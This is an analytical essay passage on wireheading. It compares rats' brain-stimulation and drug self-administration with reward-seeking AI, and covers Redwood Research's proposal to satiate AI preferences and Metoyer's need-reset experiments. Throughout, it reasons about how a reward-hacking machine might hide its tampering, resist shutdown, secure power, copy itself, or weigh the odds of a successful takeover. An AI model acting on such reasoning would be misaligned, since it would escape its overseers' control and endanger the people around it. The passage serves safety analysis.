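The drug level is steady only at its lowest point. Just after a large dose, the calculated level was about 15 micromoles per kg, and the rat waited for it to fall most of the way back before pressing again. The rat also took in about two and a half times as much cocaine per minute with large doses as with small ones. The rats took another dose when the level got low, rather than keeping it at a preferred value.

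Ranaldi, Pocock and colleagues (1999), in *Dopamine Fluctuations in the Nucleus Accumbens during Maintenance, Extinction, and Reinstatement*, measured dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward, in rats giving themselves amphetamine. The first doses of a session usually raised dopamine to a peak, but it did not stay that high for the rest of the session.

"Satiety" may be too strong a word for this. Tsibulsky and Norman define the threshold entirely by behaviour and say that their equations don't need concepts such as craving, wanting or liking. A rat with a lot of cocaine in its body might stop pressing the lever because it's content, or because the drug interferes with pressing. Either way, it is back at the lever within about 20 minutes, and an animal that could plan would have good reason to use the pause to secure its next dose.

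Tsibulsky and Norman also conclude, unusually, that cocaine itself drives the pressing after the supply ends, while its level is between the first threshold and a second, lower one. After training in which each dose required more presses than the one before, their rats pressed a lever that no longer delivered cocaine 333 times on average. They stopped at about the time the calculated drug level fell below the lower threshold. Once the rats had gone half an hour without a press, the experimenters could start them pressing again with free injections, and could stop them by giving more.

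If Tsibulsky and Norman are right, a rat that gives up after losing its supply may do so because the drug that was driving it has left its body. Most researchers take the number of presses as a measure of how much the animal wants the drug. Tsibulsky and Norman's explanation fits Olds's rat, which went to sleep after its current was cut off and started again after a single free pulse. A machine that remembers its reward and can plan to get it back wouldn't need a free reward to start again.

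Neither satiation nor fatigue seems to explain why Olds's rats did nothing to secure their supply of stimulation. The rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus never had enough, and they weren't tired in their first hours at the lever, but Olds describes them doing nothing in those hours except pressing. So the fact that machines don't get full or tired isn't enough reason to dismiss the rats as evidence. Some other limit, such as having no way to reach the experimenter's switch, would have to explain the rats' failure.

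### A cap on each step and a cap on the total

A machine does not satiate unless it is designed or trained to. The nearest equivalent to satiation is a bounded reward, but bounding the reward at each step has very different effects from bounding the total.

If an agent's reward is capped at 1 per step, receiving the maximum for 1,000 steps gives it a total of 1,000, and another 1,000 steps would add another 1,000. No amount of past reward makes the next step worth less. This agent is like the rat that pressed for 26 hours. The agent can't get more than 1 at any step, but it can increase its total by collecting the reward for longer, which requires staying switched on.

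Discounting doesn't change this. At a discount factor of 0.99, the agent's discounted total is 100 at every step, because the agent always discounts from the present. The first 100 steps deliver about 63% of the total as valued from the start, but the future is then worth 100 again, so the agent has as much to lose at any later step as it did at the first.

Suppose instead that an agent's total reward is capped, so that it gets 1 per step until it has received 1,000 and nothing after that. Once it reaches the cap, no action can bring it more reward, so it has no reward-related reason to resist being switched off. It also has no reason to keep working, which is presumably why a designer might hesitate to build it.

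Such an agent isn't safe at first, because it still has a reward of 1,000 to come and could do a lot of harm in protecting it. A designer could shorten this dangerous period by giving most of the reward early. Bostrom's secret tokens do this, since the first one gives the AI 99% of all the reward it can ever get.

The satiation in the rat experiments is closer to a limit that renews itself. The septal rat pressed 1,000 times in an hour each day, so whatever it had used up came back by the next session. The cocaine rats recovered in minutes. A machine that could receive at most 1,000 units of reward a day might stop seeking reward by evening, but switching it off would still deprive it of the next day's 1,000. Over a long enough period, a daily limit is equivalent to a per-step limit with day-long steps. Building animal satiation into a machine would therefore make it pause each time it reached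 the limit, but it would still have a reason to protect its future reward.

A fixed total also depends on the counter that tracks it. An agent that can write to its reward register can probably also reset the counter to zero. An agent whose goal is simply to get more reward through the channel would do this whenever it reached the limit, but one whose goal is the total as its designers defined it would gain nothing from a false count. Omohundro's chess machine leaves its record of wins alone for the same reason.

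In *AGI and Wireheading*, one participant points out that natural desires have limits, since people stop eating when they're full and don't jump into boiling water when they're cold. Another replies that an AGI with motives of the form "I want to do X … but not too much!" might well be a step towards safety, but that somebody would have to specify this precisely and make sure the AGI followed it, and knows of no solid answers. This aim is commonly called satisficing, which means looking for a good enough result and then stopping.

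### Paying an AI enough

*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that developers should satiate an AI's desires when this takes few resources, as long as they don't catch it behaving dangerously. The most likely candidate is an AI whose training has left it wanting high scores for their own sake. Giving a high score takes almost no resources. If the AI wants developers to compute a training update from a reward of 1, for instance, they can do so and then not use the updated version.

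The proposal starts with an analogy to hunger. Hunger didn't evolve to make people good, but hungry people can still be good so long as they can get food honestly. Almost anyone would lie or steal if that were the only way to eat. Redwood Research also compares the AI to a dog. A hungry dog will work hard for a trainer who controls the food, but hunger makes it less helpful if it's out of the trainer's sight or has found a spilled bag of food. Much of the work developers most want from AIs, such as AI safety research, is hard to check, so the AI is often like the dog out of its trainer's sight.

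To find out how much to pay, developers would offer the AI a choice on real tasks. It could take a guaranteed payment, perhaps with a small bonus for good work, or a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. If it lost the gamble, it would get a neutral outcome, such as no payment. The developers would adjust the guaranteed payment until the AI was roughly indifferent between the two options. They would then give it that payment after every task unless they caught it undermining their control.

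To see why this might prevent a rebellion, set the value of the best cheap outcome at 1 and the neutral outcome at 0. An AI that is indifferent between the payment and the gamble values the payment at 0.99. Let c be its confidence that the developers will really pay, and let p be its chance of successfully taking control. If a failed attempt brings 0 and a successful one brings 1, the AI does better by cooperating whenever

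p < 0.99 × c

An AI that is 90% confident of receiving the promised reward would rebel only if its chance of success were above about 89%. That is a high threshold for a system that people can still stop. The threshold would be much lower for an AI that thought the developers were probably lying.

The calculation depends on how much the AI would gain by taking control. Redwood Research assumes that developers can satisfy the AI's wants separately for each task, which would be possible if it cared only about its score on the current task. If it cared instead about its total reward over all tasks, and taking control would let it collect 100 times as much as it could under its developers, the same 90% confidence would prevent a rebellion only if the chance of success were below about 0.9%. Even with the maximum reward on each task, the AI would still want more tasks. Redwood Research gives a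 related example of an AI that wants developers to store its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, permanently. Developers can't satisfy that want separately for each task.

The proposal uses "satiation" for two effects that don't always occur together. The first is that an AI that already gets ample reward has little to gain by rebelling. This requires only a ceiling on what it can gain, and the AI could still want its reward as strongly as ever. The second is that the desire itself has less influence on what the AI does, as a person who has eaten can think about other things. Olds's septal rat was satiated in this second sense, which a ceiling doesn't produce. The hypothalamic rats got all the current they could press for and didn't turn their attention to anything else.

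Redwood Research relies on the second effect for part of the benefit. It hopes that an AI that is mostly helpful but also wants high scores would be free to do the work properly once it had its score. This seems possible for an AI with mixed motives, but there's little reason to expect it from one that wants only reward. Redwood Research points out that such an AI should in theory try just as hard for the bonus as it did for the full reward.

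The mixture could also include worse motives. In one of Redwood Research's examples, 90% of an AI's motivation takes few resources to satisfy and the other 10% is a desire for power. Satisfying the 90% leaves an AI that pursues power almost exclusively, although it would still be unusually afraid of getting caught, because it would then lose whatever was satisfying the 90%. Redwood Research thinks this could sometimes be a decisive reason not to satisfy the preferences that take few resources.

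Developers would also have to find out what the AI wants. When a version of the proposed choice was tried on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model mostly denied having preferences. In one trial it reluctantly chose a donation to charity. It's hard to know whether to believe such a denial, since an AI might hide a desire for reward if it expected people to disapprove.

Redwood Research presents the method mainly as a way to get honest work out of AIs that can't yet take control, and doesn't claim that it would hold for AIs vastly more powerful than humanity. Redwood expects a reward-seeking AI to stay peaceful only while people reliably reward it and rebellion would probably fail, so the proposal is not a version of the idle view.

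### Whether a machine would mind the effort

Fatigue has no obvious counterpart in a program, but the idle view needs something like it. The words "bother" and "harder" in Bach's Lebowski theorem both assume that the machine dislikes effort. The assumption is easier to see if the value of a plan is written as

expected reward − k × effort

where k is the amount of reward that the agent would give up to avoid one unit of effort. If making paperclips and hacking would bring the same reward, any k above zero makes the agent prefer whichever is easier. If k is zero, the two plans are equally good, and the agent has no reason to choose the easy one.

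A defender of the theorem could instead take "harder" to mean slower. Because it discounts later reward, a machine that never tired would still prefer a quick hack to a slow task. This seems a good reason to expect hacking, but it doesn't show that the machine would be idle afterwards, because once reward arrives at every step, the machine can guard it without delaying it.

Animals respond to how much work a reward takes. In experiments reported in *The ascending limb of the cocaine unit dose–response function in rats*, rats waited longer between doses when each dose took 50 presses instead of one, and at 50 presses they didn't always keep taking the smaller doses. But one rat in Tsibulsky and Norman's 2022 study made 403 presses for a single dose. If Tsibulsky and Norman are right that rats give up when the drug level falls too low to keep them pressing, a rat stops because it has run out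 of time to earn the next dose, not because it dislikes the work.

One participant in the Numenta thread thinks that an AGI would be lazy only if programmers made it so, and that they would have no reason to do that if they wanted it to earn money. In this participant's view, the AGI would work as hard as it could and stop to sleep only if sleep turned out to be necessary for intelligence. When it ran out of great ideas, it would carry out good ones, and then try anything slightly better than nothing.

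The participant compares this with a chess match that Alice is clearly winning against Bob, who refuses to resign. Alice takes another of his pawns. If somebody asked her why, since she could win without it, she would find the question strange. Taking the pawn may raise her chance of winning only from 99.999% to 99.9991%, but she has to move, and no other move is better.

A machine that had secured its reward could keep working to protect it. If nobody was planning to switch it off, it could turn to the risk of a power cut, then to the chance that some clever person would find an unforeseen way to stop it, and then to the danger that a nuclear war would destroy its building. The same could apply to an agent with a fixed total of reward, because it could never be completely certain that it had received everything and could always try to become a little more certain.

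The participant who expected a machine to choose something easier than wiping out humanity replies that this is because wiping out humanity would take real time, energy and power, not because the machine would be lazy. The participant also doubts that such extreme measures would be needed, because people would struggle to find a way to switch off the machine that it, being far more capable, hadn't foreseen. Another contributor expects any AGI to face limits on energy, time and storage, as living things do.

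Running a machine uses up resources, but in most cases this gives a wireheaded machine little reason to rest. Using a resource for one purpose matters when it could be used for another. A company's computers could be earning money, and an animal that spends energy on fighting has less for finding food. A machine that already receives the maximum reward has no better use for its spare computing time than protecting that reward. A shortage of electricity or computing power might even encourage it to get more.

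The risk of detection is a stronger reason for inaction, because detection threatens the reward itself. A machine that has quietly altered its reward may be safe as long as nobody looks. If it tried to take over the building's power supply, people would probably notice and investigate, so it might do best to behave normally. But it would stay inactive only while that was the safest course. It might act if it expected people to discover the hack anyway, or if it found a way to protect itself unseen.

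A dislike of effort would therefore mostly affect how a machine protects itself, leading it to prefer hiding to fighting and threats to mass killing. To stop the machine from protecting itself at all, the dislike would have to outweigh everything the machine could gain from protection. That gain can be a large part of its expected reward even when the danger at each step is small.

Language models, at least, could probably become lazy without anyone building laziness in. Redwood Research suggests that they could pick up something like human laziness from the human writing they learn from. Training might also leave a model with a drive to be efficient, which would have more influence once the model had most of the reward it was seeking. A coding model that used to keep trying after its program had failed its tests ten times might then give up.

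An AI that slacks off when most of its reward is guaranteed would be a nuisance to developers, but Redwood Research finds this somewhat reassuring. Such an AI is evidently not pursuing the rest of its reward ruthlessly, so it seems less likely to take control of anything to get it. Developers who want useful work would be tempted to train the laziness away. Redwood Research worries that this could cause "hedonic adaptation", in which the AI stops being satisfied by rewards that are easy to provide. An AI trained to work hard for the last 1% of its reward might also be more willing to take risks to get it.

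## Hunger and other competing needs

A rat that always wants more brain stimulation still needs food and water. Hunger is a homeostatic drive, a motive that grows as some bodily quantity moves away from its set point and fades as the quantity returns. Such a drive could pull an animal away from the lever, but a machine in control of its own reward would have no such drive unless somebody built one in. At some electrode sites, however, hunger also makes the stimulation more attractive.

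### How needs change the value of the current

Olds tested rats at several current levels, on some days when they were full and on others after 24 hours without food. At 10 microamperes, one rat pressed about three times as often when hungry as when full, but hunger made no difference at the other levels. Olds tested sites towards the front and back of the hypothalamus, and found large effects of hunger only towards the back.

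At other sites, sex hormones affected how much animals pressed. Olds castrated a rat with an electrode in the caudate nucleus, a structure in the forebrain, and then injected it with testosterone. While its hormone level was high, the rat pressed readily for 15 microamperes. When the level fell, it wouldn't press even for 55. Olds repeated this cycle several times with the same result. Among 16 rats with electrodes in various places, those that pressed more when hungry tended to press less after testosterone, and vice versa. He concluded that the brain has separate reward systems for food and sex, so an animal's desire for the current depends on which system the electrode reaches.

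*Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (*Science*, 1962) reports that every rat that started eating when the experimenters switched on the current also pressed for that current at a high rate. Going without food often made the rats press much faster.

Hungry rats might press faster just because they are restless. To test this, *Curve-shift analysis of self-stimulation in food-restricted rats* (1995) measured how fast rats pressed at each of a series of pulse frequencies. Greater vigor would raise the rats' top speed, whereas more rewarding pulses would let them reach half their top speed at a lower frequency. Food-restricted rats did reach half their top speed at a lower frequency, so hunger seems to have made the pulses more rewarding.

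Other needs seem not to change the value of brain stimulation. In *On the neural computation of utility* (1996), Shizgal and Conover describe giving rats a diuretic that depleted their salt. The rats found salt water much more attractive but worked about as hard for stimulation as before. In another experiment, rats chose between stimulation alone and the same stimulation with a squirt of sugar solution. They preferred the combination as long as the solution drained out of their stomachs through a tube. When the experimenters closed the tube, the rats took in about 30 ml in half an hour, a very large meal for a rat, and the preference disappeared. Two rats came to prefer the stimulation without the sugar. The full stomach barely changed how hard the rats worked for stimulation alone.

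Shizgal and Conover's explanation is that the brain converts the values of food, salt and everything else an animal might want to a single scale so that it can choose between them. The brain adjusts for bodily needs before this conversion, and the electrode acts after it. The rat in effect learns that the lever delivers something valuable without learning what it is, so its brain can't value the current less because the rat has just eaten.

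This is hard to reconcile with the effects of hunger, and with the finding in *Neurophysiological analysis of brain stimulation reward* (Rolls, Burton and Mora, 1980) that monkeys stimulated themselves less at some sites when they were full. The results may differ because the electrodes reached different cells, or because prolonged food restriction affects the brain in ways that one large meal doesn't reverse.

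Shizgal and Conover's experiments show how a need can draw an animal away from the current. The salt-depleted rats gave up pulses they would otherwise have worked for and took salt water instead. The current had lost none of its value, but salt water had become more valuable to them. But in a book chapter also called *On the neural computation of utility*, Shizgal reports that when he and Conover made the stimulation strong enough, rats offered a choice between it and sugar solution took only the stimulation.

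### Whether rats starve at the lever

According to a common story, a rat with a wire in its brain will press a lever until it starves. The story comes largely from an experiment reported in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation* (Routtenberg and Lindy, 1965). The rats could eat only during a limited period each day, when brain stimulation was also available.

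Some of the rats pressed for current during what Shizgal calls their "sole daily opportunity to eat". Later writers call this self-starvation, a term that Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, use for a hungry animal's preference for the current over food, whether or not the animal dies. A rat that kept this up every day would presumably have died. Rossi and Stutz write that, both in their own experiment and in Routtenberg and Lindy's, the effect appeared mainly with electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that runs through the hypothalamus. Half of their own rats kept pressing for food at a steady rate, even though eating left them less time for the current.

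In an experiment published in 1965 and summarised by Rossi and Stutz, Spies also found that the site of the electrode mattered when hungry rats had to choose between food and current. Rats with electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus chose the current even after long periods without food, but those with electrodes elsewhere showed no such preference.

The feeding schedule probably contributed as well. Routtenberg later found that rats on restricted feeding also starved themselves when they had a running wheel and no electrode. Epling and Pierce (1988), who were trying to explain self-starvation in people, suggest that hard exercise suppresses appetite, so the animal eats less and loses weight. The weight loss would then make exercise more rewarding, so the animal would run more and eat still less.

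Something similar may have happened at the lever. In *Runway performance of rats for brain stimulation or food reward*, hungry rats ran faster to reach current, while rats that had just received free current ran more slowly to reach food. If Routtenberg and Lindy's rats responded the same way, a rat that started the feeding period at the stimulation lever would have become less interested in food with each pulse. By the next day, its hunger would have made the current more attractive.

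Rats with longer access to food don't seem to have this problem. The rat that Valenstein and Beer left with the lever for 20 days was still pressing at the end. No rat can live that long without water, so it must have stopped at times to drink, and almost certainly to eat. Its average rate of pressing was still high, so an animal can put a great deal of effort into getting the current and look after itself well enough to survive.

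Economists would say that the rats' choices depend on whether the current can substitute for food. Green and Rachlin, in *Economic substitutability of electrical brain stimulation, food, and water*, gave rats two levers and varied how many presses each reward required. When both levers delivered current, the rats switched readily to the one that required fewer presses. They switched least when one lever delivered food and the other water, as expected, since neither can replace the other.

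Shizgal notes that the current substitutes well for food and water in an open economy, where animals also get food outside the experiment. In a closed economy, where a rat has to earn all its food at the lever, requiring more presses for each reward affects its demand for food and its demand for current differently. This makes sense if an animal accepts the current in place of a meal only when another meal is coming. The rats that gave up their only chance to eat are the exception, because they had no other meal coming that day.

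### When the current comes for free

Some rats may have neglected food because the current switched off their hunger, as Spies suggested, or because they were as hungry as ever but preferred the current. Rossi and Stutz found a way to distinguish between these explanations.

Rossi and Stutz gave 16 rats water for only half an hour a day, and for four days the rats could spend that half hour pressing one lever for water or another for electric current to the brain. Eight rats almost stopped pressing for water. When the experimenters repeated the test with food, the same eight almost stopped pressing for food. A tape recorder stored the timing of every pulse each rat gave itself during these sessions. Rossi and Stutz then disconnected the current lever and delivered pulses to each rat's brain with the timing it had recorded, while the lever for food or water still worked. Now that the rats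 received the same current without having to press for it, they pressed for food and water at least about as much as they did with no current.

The current had therefore not removed their hunger or thirst. These rats had neglected food because they couldn't press both levers at once and they preferred the current. When the current came without a lever press, they could eat without giving it up. Some doubt remains, because pulses delivered on a recorded schedule might be less rewarding than pulses a rat times for itself, and Rossi and Stutz didn't measure how much the rats valued them.

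Playback is closer to a wireheaded machine's situation than lever pressing is, because a machine that has set its reward to the maximum doesn't have to keep pressing anything. During playback, the rats turned to their other needs, food and water. If a machine cares only about its reward, the only other thing worth attending to is whether the reward will continue.

The playback lasted only half an hour a day, but Furlanetti, Döbrössy and colleagues (2015), in *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation*, stimulated twelve rats continuously on both sides of the brain for three to six weeks. The researchers were studying a treatment for severe depression that stimulates the medial forebrain bundle, the tract where most of the rats that neglected food had their electrodes. Four more rats had electrodes but no current, and all sixteen could eat and drink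 whenever they liked.

The stimulated rats ate about 25% less for up to 20 days. They lost 4 to 6% of their weight, reaching their lowest point after one to three weeks, and then regained it while the stimulation continued. They drank as much water and sugar solution as before. They also moved around more. Their activity was about 406% of its earlier level on the first day, though this varied widely between rats, and about 169% on the second. The average had fallen to about 130% by the end of four days of filming. Furlanetti and colleagues interpret the extra movement as exploring and searching.

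This is the closest biological case to reward that stays on without effort, but nobody knows whether the rats found the stimulation rewarding. Furlanetti and colleagues did not give them a lever for the current or a choice between a place with it and a place without it. They chose the site because of its role in reward and set the strength just below the level that caused side effects such as turning in circles, but neither choice guarantees that a rat would have worked for the stimulation. Even if it was rewarding at first, the effect may have faded because the stimulation was constant.

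Furlanetti and colleagues found that a rat can keep eating during weeks of stimulation of this tract. They write that their results "unambiguously refute" the idea that such stimulation is incompatible with an animal's welfare. But they acknowledge that the results don't show whether a rat would choose stimulation over food, because their rats could eat without giving up any stimulation.

The rats became more active. If the stimulation was rewarding, this counts against the simplest form of the idle view, which holds that an agent with guaranteed reward has no reason to do anything. But the current may have driven the movement directly, just as it makes some animals eat or gnaw, so the evidence is weak either way.

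None of these rats could keep the current on. Shizgal describes other rats that could restart it. They would press one lever to start a long train of pulses and leave alone a second lever that turned it off. If the experimenter interrupted the train, the rat immediately rushed to the first lever and restarted the pulses. Shizgal infers that a rat would try to prevent the interruption if it could. He proposes measuring how hard it would try by offering it another reward for letting the train end, but he knew of nobody who had done the experiment.

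These rats are better evidence of how animals respond to losing their supply of stimulation than the ones at Olds's lever, because they had a way to restart the current and used it. But they acted after the current stopped, and restarting it is much easier than predicting who might cut it off.

### Electricity instead of food

Hunger interrupts whatever an animal is doing, which helps keep the animal alive. A rat that leaves the lever to eat will be alive to press it tomorrow, but it eats because it's hungry and not, as far as anybody knows, so that it can press the lever again.

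A machine also needs electricity and working hardware, but running low on them doesn't automatically trigger anything like hunger. It would look after its power supply only if it had worked out that its reward depended on the supply, or had learned to do so from experience. The calculating man in *AGI and Wireheading* treats his body the same way, eating and sleeping well because his health serves his goal.

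The lack of hunger makes some machines less dangerous than a rat and others more dangerous. A program too simple to understand where its power comes from would keep collecting reward until its battery ran out, whereas a rat would at least get hungry. A machine that does understand would have a reason to protect its power supply even when it had enough for now. A rat that has eaten stops looking for food for a while, but a machine with enough electricity for this year could still gain by securing next year's.

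The rats that neglected food might seem to show that a wireheaded machine would neglect its power supply too. Whether it would depends on what looking after the supply costs. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 per step only while it stays at its lever, and its battery will run out in 20 steps. Fetching a new power source that will last forever takes 20 steps, during which it gets nothing. With a discount factor of γ, the two choices are worth

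stay: (1 − γ²⁰) / (1 − γ)

fetch power: γ²⁰ / (1 − γ)

If the discount factor γ is 0.99, staying is worth about 18 and fetching power about 82, so the agent leaves the lever. If γ is 0.9, staying is worth about 8.8 and fetching power about 1.2, so the agent stays. An agent that discounts later reward heavily will therefore run out of power at the lever, much as a rat that gave up its only meal every day would presumably have starved.

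If the agent has instead fixed its reward at 1, the reward keeps coming while the agent is away from the lever, so it loses no reward by fetching power. Even at a γ of 0.9, it gets the 8.8 while fetching it and the 1.2 afterwards. The conflict that led the rats to neglect food has disappeared, as it did when Rossi and Stutz played back the recordings. The starving rat is therefore a poor guide to a machine that gets its reward without continuous effort, but a better one to a machine that has to keep repeating its hack and gives most weight to rewards in the next few steps.

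People will usually supply a machine's electricity, so it may have no cause to look for more, which supports the idle view. Laboratory rats didn't have to find their own food either. But the machine would still depend on people who could stop paying for its electricity, especially if it had stopped doing useful work. A hungry rat can't tell whether its keeper is late or has decided to stop feeding it, whereas a capable machine might recognise such a decision and might act before the power went off.

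### The motives an addict keeps

Human addicts also have needs besides the drug, and many of these involve other people. In *AGI and Wireheading*, one participant accepts addicts as an analogy for wireheaded machines, but points out that addicts still have ordinary human motives alongside the drive to take drugs, including a reluctance to kill their friends. A machine would have no such reluctance unless its designers managed to give it one.

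Besides affection, self-interest probably also holds addicts back. An addict who killed a relative to prevent an intervention would probably end up in prison, where drugs are harder to get, so even one who cared only about the drug would usually do better to lie. A machine would have a similar reason for caution as long as people could catch it and shut it down, but it wouldn't have the affection. A machine that people could no longer stop would have neither restraint, and no addicts are in that position, so we can't learn from them how it would behave.

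Human motives can also weaken. The same participant imagines that people with families would be horrified at neglecting them for direct brain stimulation, but that people already addicted might be just as horrified at giving it up for a family. If so, social motives are most effective before someone starts. Another participant suggests that people are reluctant to wirehead partly because they were raised to see addiction as shameful, and that this teaching may rest on instincts that evolved because addiction is bad for survival. A machine might lack both the upbringing and the instincts.

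Some human motives make addicts more dangerous. People hurt each other out of anger, jealousy and wounded pride, and an addict confronted by his family may feel all three. A machine without these feelings wouldn't lash out at somebody for trying to help it. But it could still stop someone from switching it off if that threatened its only goal.

Designers could try to build in the missing restraint. The participant hopes people will learn to build machines with a strong drive not to kill, but is much less confident that this will work or that every programmer would follow the instructions.

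## Artificial agents given needs of their own

Some researchers have given machines an equivalent of hunger and thirst, partly in the hope that an agent that can have enough of something will be safer than one that always seeks more. Because these experiments build an animal-like limit into a machine, they should show the effects of that limit more directly than the rat experiments do.

### Reward as relief

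In homeostatic reinforcement learning, an agent has artificial needs and earns reward by relieving them. According to Metoyer's summary, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) define reward as a reduction in a drive that depends on the body's needs. They prove that an agent seeking this reward behaves the same way as one trying to keep its body stable.

In Metoyer's version there are three needs, h₁, h₂ and h₃, each between 0 (fully satisfied) and 1. The drive is the sum of their squares:

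D(h) = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

The reward at each step is the amount by which the drive falls:

rₜ = D(hₜ) − D(hₜ₊₁)

If the drive rises, the reward is negative. Squaring makes large needs more urgent than small ones. Lowering a need from 1 to 0.9 gives a reward of 0.19, while lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 gives 0.03.

When the rewards from a whole episode are added up, each drive in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain:

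[D(h₀) − D(h₁)] + [D(h₁) − D(h₂)] + … + [D(h_T₋₁) − D(h_T)] = D(h₀) − D(h_T)

The drive can't fall below 0, so the total relief can't exceed the starting drive. Metoyer's agents start with all three needs at 0.5, which gives a starting drive of 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. That is the most relief they can earn in an episode, however long it lasts.

Relieving the same needs repeatedly doesn't increase the total reward. Suppose an agent sets all its needs to 0 in the first step and earns 0.75. If each need grows by 1/160 per step, after 80 steps all three are back at 0.5, and the agent has lost 0.75 as they grew. A second reset earns the 0.75 back, so the total is still 0.75, or slightly less with discounting, because the losses come before the relief that makes up for them.

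The ceiling also affects how the agent should respond to being switched off. At any moment, the most relief it can still earn is its present drive. If this is its only reward and its needs are all at 0, the agent is therefore like one that has reached a cap on its total reward. It then loses nothing by being switched off, provided that being switched off also counts as 0.

Suppose this agent can reset its needs whenever it likes, and somebody removes that ability but leaves the agent running. If nothing else relieves its needs and each grows by 1/160 per step until it reaches 1, the drive climbs to 3. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent loses about 1.1 in reward. It would therefore have a reason to defend its source of relief but not its own existence, and it would do better switched off than left running without relief.

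### The case for agents that can have enough

In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Roland Pihlakas argues for building agents with several needs, each with a target range, so that too much counts against the agent as well as too little. Such an agent would stay idle once all its needs were in range. If told to make 100 paperclips, it would stop at about 100. This resembles the idle view, except that the idleness comes from the agent's design rather than from its control over its own reward. Pihlakas concedes that some needs renew themselves, as a person's need for novelty does each day. He also expects such an agent to accept correction, because an agent whose targets may change gains little from planning indefinitely far ahead.

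A commenter on the post objects by describing an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and mildly dislikes every thought and action. It wouldn't build a fortress around the bin to remove a tiny risk. But it could rent a server, copy itself there and delete the code that makes the copy lazy. The copy would work tirelessly to raise the probability of success from 99.99% to 99.9999%, and the original would have spent almost no effort.

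Pihlakas agrees that this could happen, but doubts that the original could make the copy without losing anything. A well-designed agent would have many goals, would treat damage done by its copy as a setback to them, and would stop building walls once other goals became more pressing. It would also understand that the people who ordered the paperclips meant to take them away. These answers work for an agent that already wants most of what its owners want, but not for one whose needs are all readings on its own gauges, because that agent could satisfy all its needs at once by changing the readings.

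### An agent that can reset its needs

Metoyer tested what happens when an agent can do this in two grid worlds, DoorKey and KeyCorridor. In DoorKey, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, it has 270 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. Finishing quickly earns a reward of nearly 1, and finishing at the last moment earns 0.1. The agent also has needs to see new views, pick things up and open doors, and it relieves each need by doing that activity. These needs are meant to guide it towards the actions the task requires.

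Both worlds include an action that normally does nothing. In some runs, Metoyer made it a reset button that set all three needs to 0. The agent could press it at any time, and pressing it in the first step gave the whole reward of 0.75.

Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, for two million steps per run. A run counted as solved if the agent finished the task in at least 90% of episodes towards the end of training. In DoorKey, 71 of 80 runs were solved without the button, but only 2 of 80 with it. In KeyCorridor, all 20 runs were solved without the button and none of 20 with it. Metoyer had expected 6 of 20 to be solved with the button.

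The agents with the button acted almost at random. In DoorKey, the entropy of their choices, a measure of randomness, was typically between 1.84 and 1.94, out of a maximum of 1.946 for seven actions. They picked up the key in 73 to 92% of episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17%. Most episodes ran nearly to the time limit.

Their needs nevertheless stayed low. When Metoyer ran the trained agents again on 200 layouts of DoorKey, their average drive over time was between 0.018 and 0.043, compared with 0.75 at the start. They earned 93 to 96% of the maximum possible relief.

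The trained agents pressed the button on 6 to 10% of steps when their needs grew slowly, and on 19 to 27% when needs grew four times as fast. An agent choosing at random would press it on about 14% of steps. The trained agents did not press it constantly, as a rat presses a lever. Metoyer therefore thinks it safer to say that they failed to learn the task than that they learned to tamper.

The agents did better at DoorKey with artificial needs than without them, unless they had a button that let them reset those needs themselves. They solved it in all 20 runs with slowly growing needs and no button, in 11 of 20 with the task reward alone, and in 1 of 20 with needs and the button. Most of the benefit seems to have come from rewarding the agents for steps towards the goal, because they learned about as fast with needs that never grew back.

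With a penalty for each button press, agents solved the task again, in 3 of 20 runs at a penalty of 0.01 and in all 20 at 0.1. Metoyer had predicted only 3 of 20 at 0.1. The larger penalty probably had such a strong effect because it made an agent that pressed at random lose more than it gained. An agent pressing on one step in seven would lose a discounted total of about 1.4 at the larger penalty, nearly twice the 0.75 it could gain in relief, but only about 0.14 at the smaller one.

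### Why the best policy still finishes the task

The agents were not getting as much reward as they could, although their failure looks like a small version of what the idle view predicts, since they were satisfied and got nothing done. An agent that doesn't finish the task can earn a total of at most 0.75 in an episode, however often it presses the button. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each world and found that every layout had a route that finished the task and earned more than that. In the settings with the button, the best routes earned at least 1.46 after discounting, more than twice what the trained agents got in DoorKey.

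These routes included very little tampering. With slowly growing needs, the best route in DoorKey included one button press on 143 layouts and two on 57. When the needs grew faster, it included two presses on all 200. An agent maximising this reward would typically press the button once at the start, collect the relief and then finish the task.

So the fault was in the agents' learning rather than their incentives. Under this reward, the best policy is both to wirehead and to do the work, and a better learner would presumably come closer to it. We therefore can't infer from these agents that a more capable machine would stop being useful, or stop being dangerous, after getting control of its reward. However, Metoyer's checks assume an agent that can see the whole grid, while the trained agents saw only a small area around them, so the best policy for them might be somewhat different.

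Metoyer suggests an explanation but does not test it. An agent that presses at random resets its needs about every seventh step, when each has grown to only about 0.04 at the slower rate. It therefore gets most of the available relief before it has learned anything. The remaining gains come from timing the presses better. They are small, but so frequent that they may drown out the occasional reward for reaching the goal.

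A rat that gives up food for electrical brain stimulation already knows how to eat. Most of the agents had no such habit to lose, so "addiction" is a poor description of what happened to them. In 79 of the 80 DoorKey runs with the button, the agent reached the goal by accident at some point, usually early in training. It later failed in 77 of these runs, and had partly learned the task first in only 7 of those 77.

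Some agents without the button neglected their needs in a way that looks more like the rats. When needs grew quickly in DoorKey, many agents kept dropping the key and picking it up again. At a growth rate of 1/30 per step, 18 of 20 runs ended like this. At 1/20, these agents kept their need to pick things up fairly low while the other two needs rose close to the maximum, and they ended each episode with negative relief, between −1.54 and −1.27. Unlike the rats that pressed for current instead of eating, which got what they preferred, these agents could have earned more by finishing the task. In KeyCorridor, the same habit appeared early in training and then disappeared.

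Whether total reward has a ceiling also affects this behaviour. In a comparison, Metoyer gave agents a fixed bonus each time they picked something up and no penalty in between. In all 20 runs, the agents ended up repeating the pick-up, about 297 times per episode. If a machine is rewarded for relieving its needs but not penalised as they grow, its total reward has no ceiling, even though its needs look limited.

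### Language models that grade themselves

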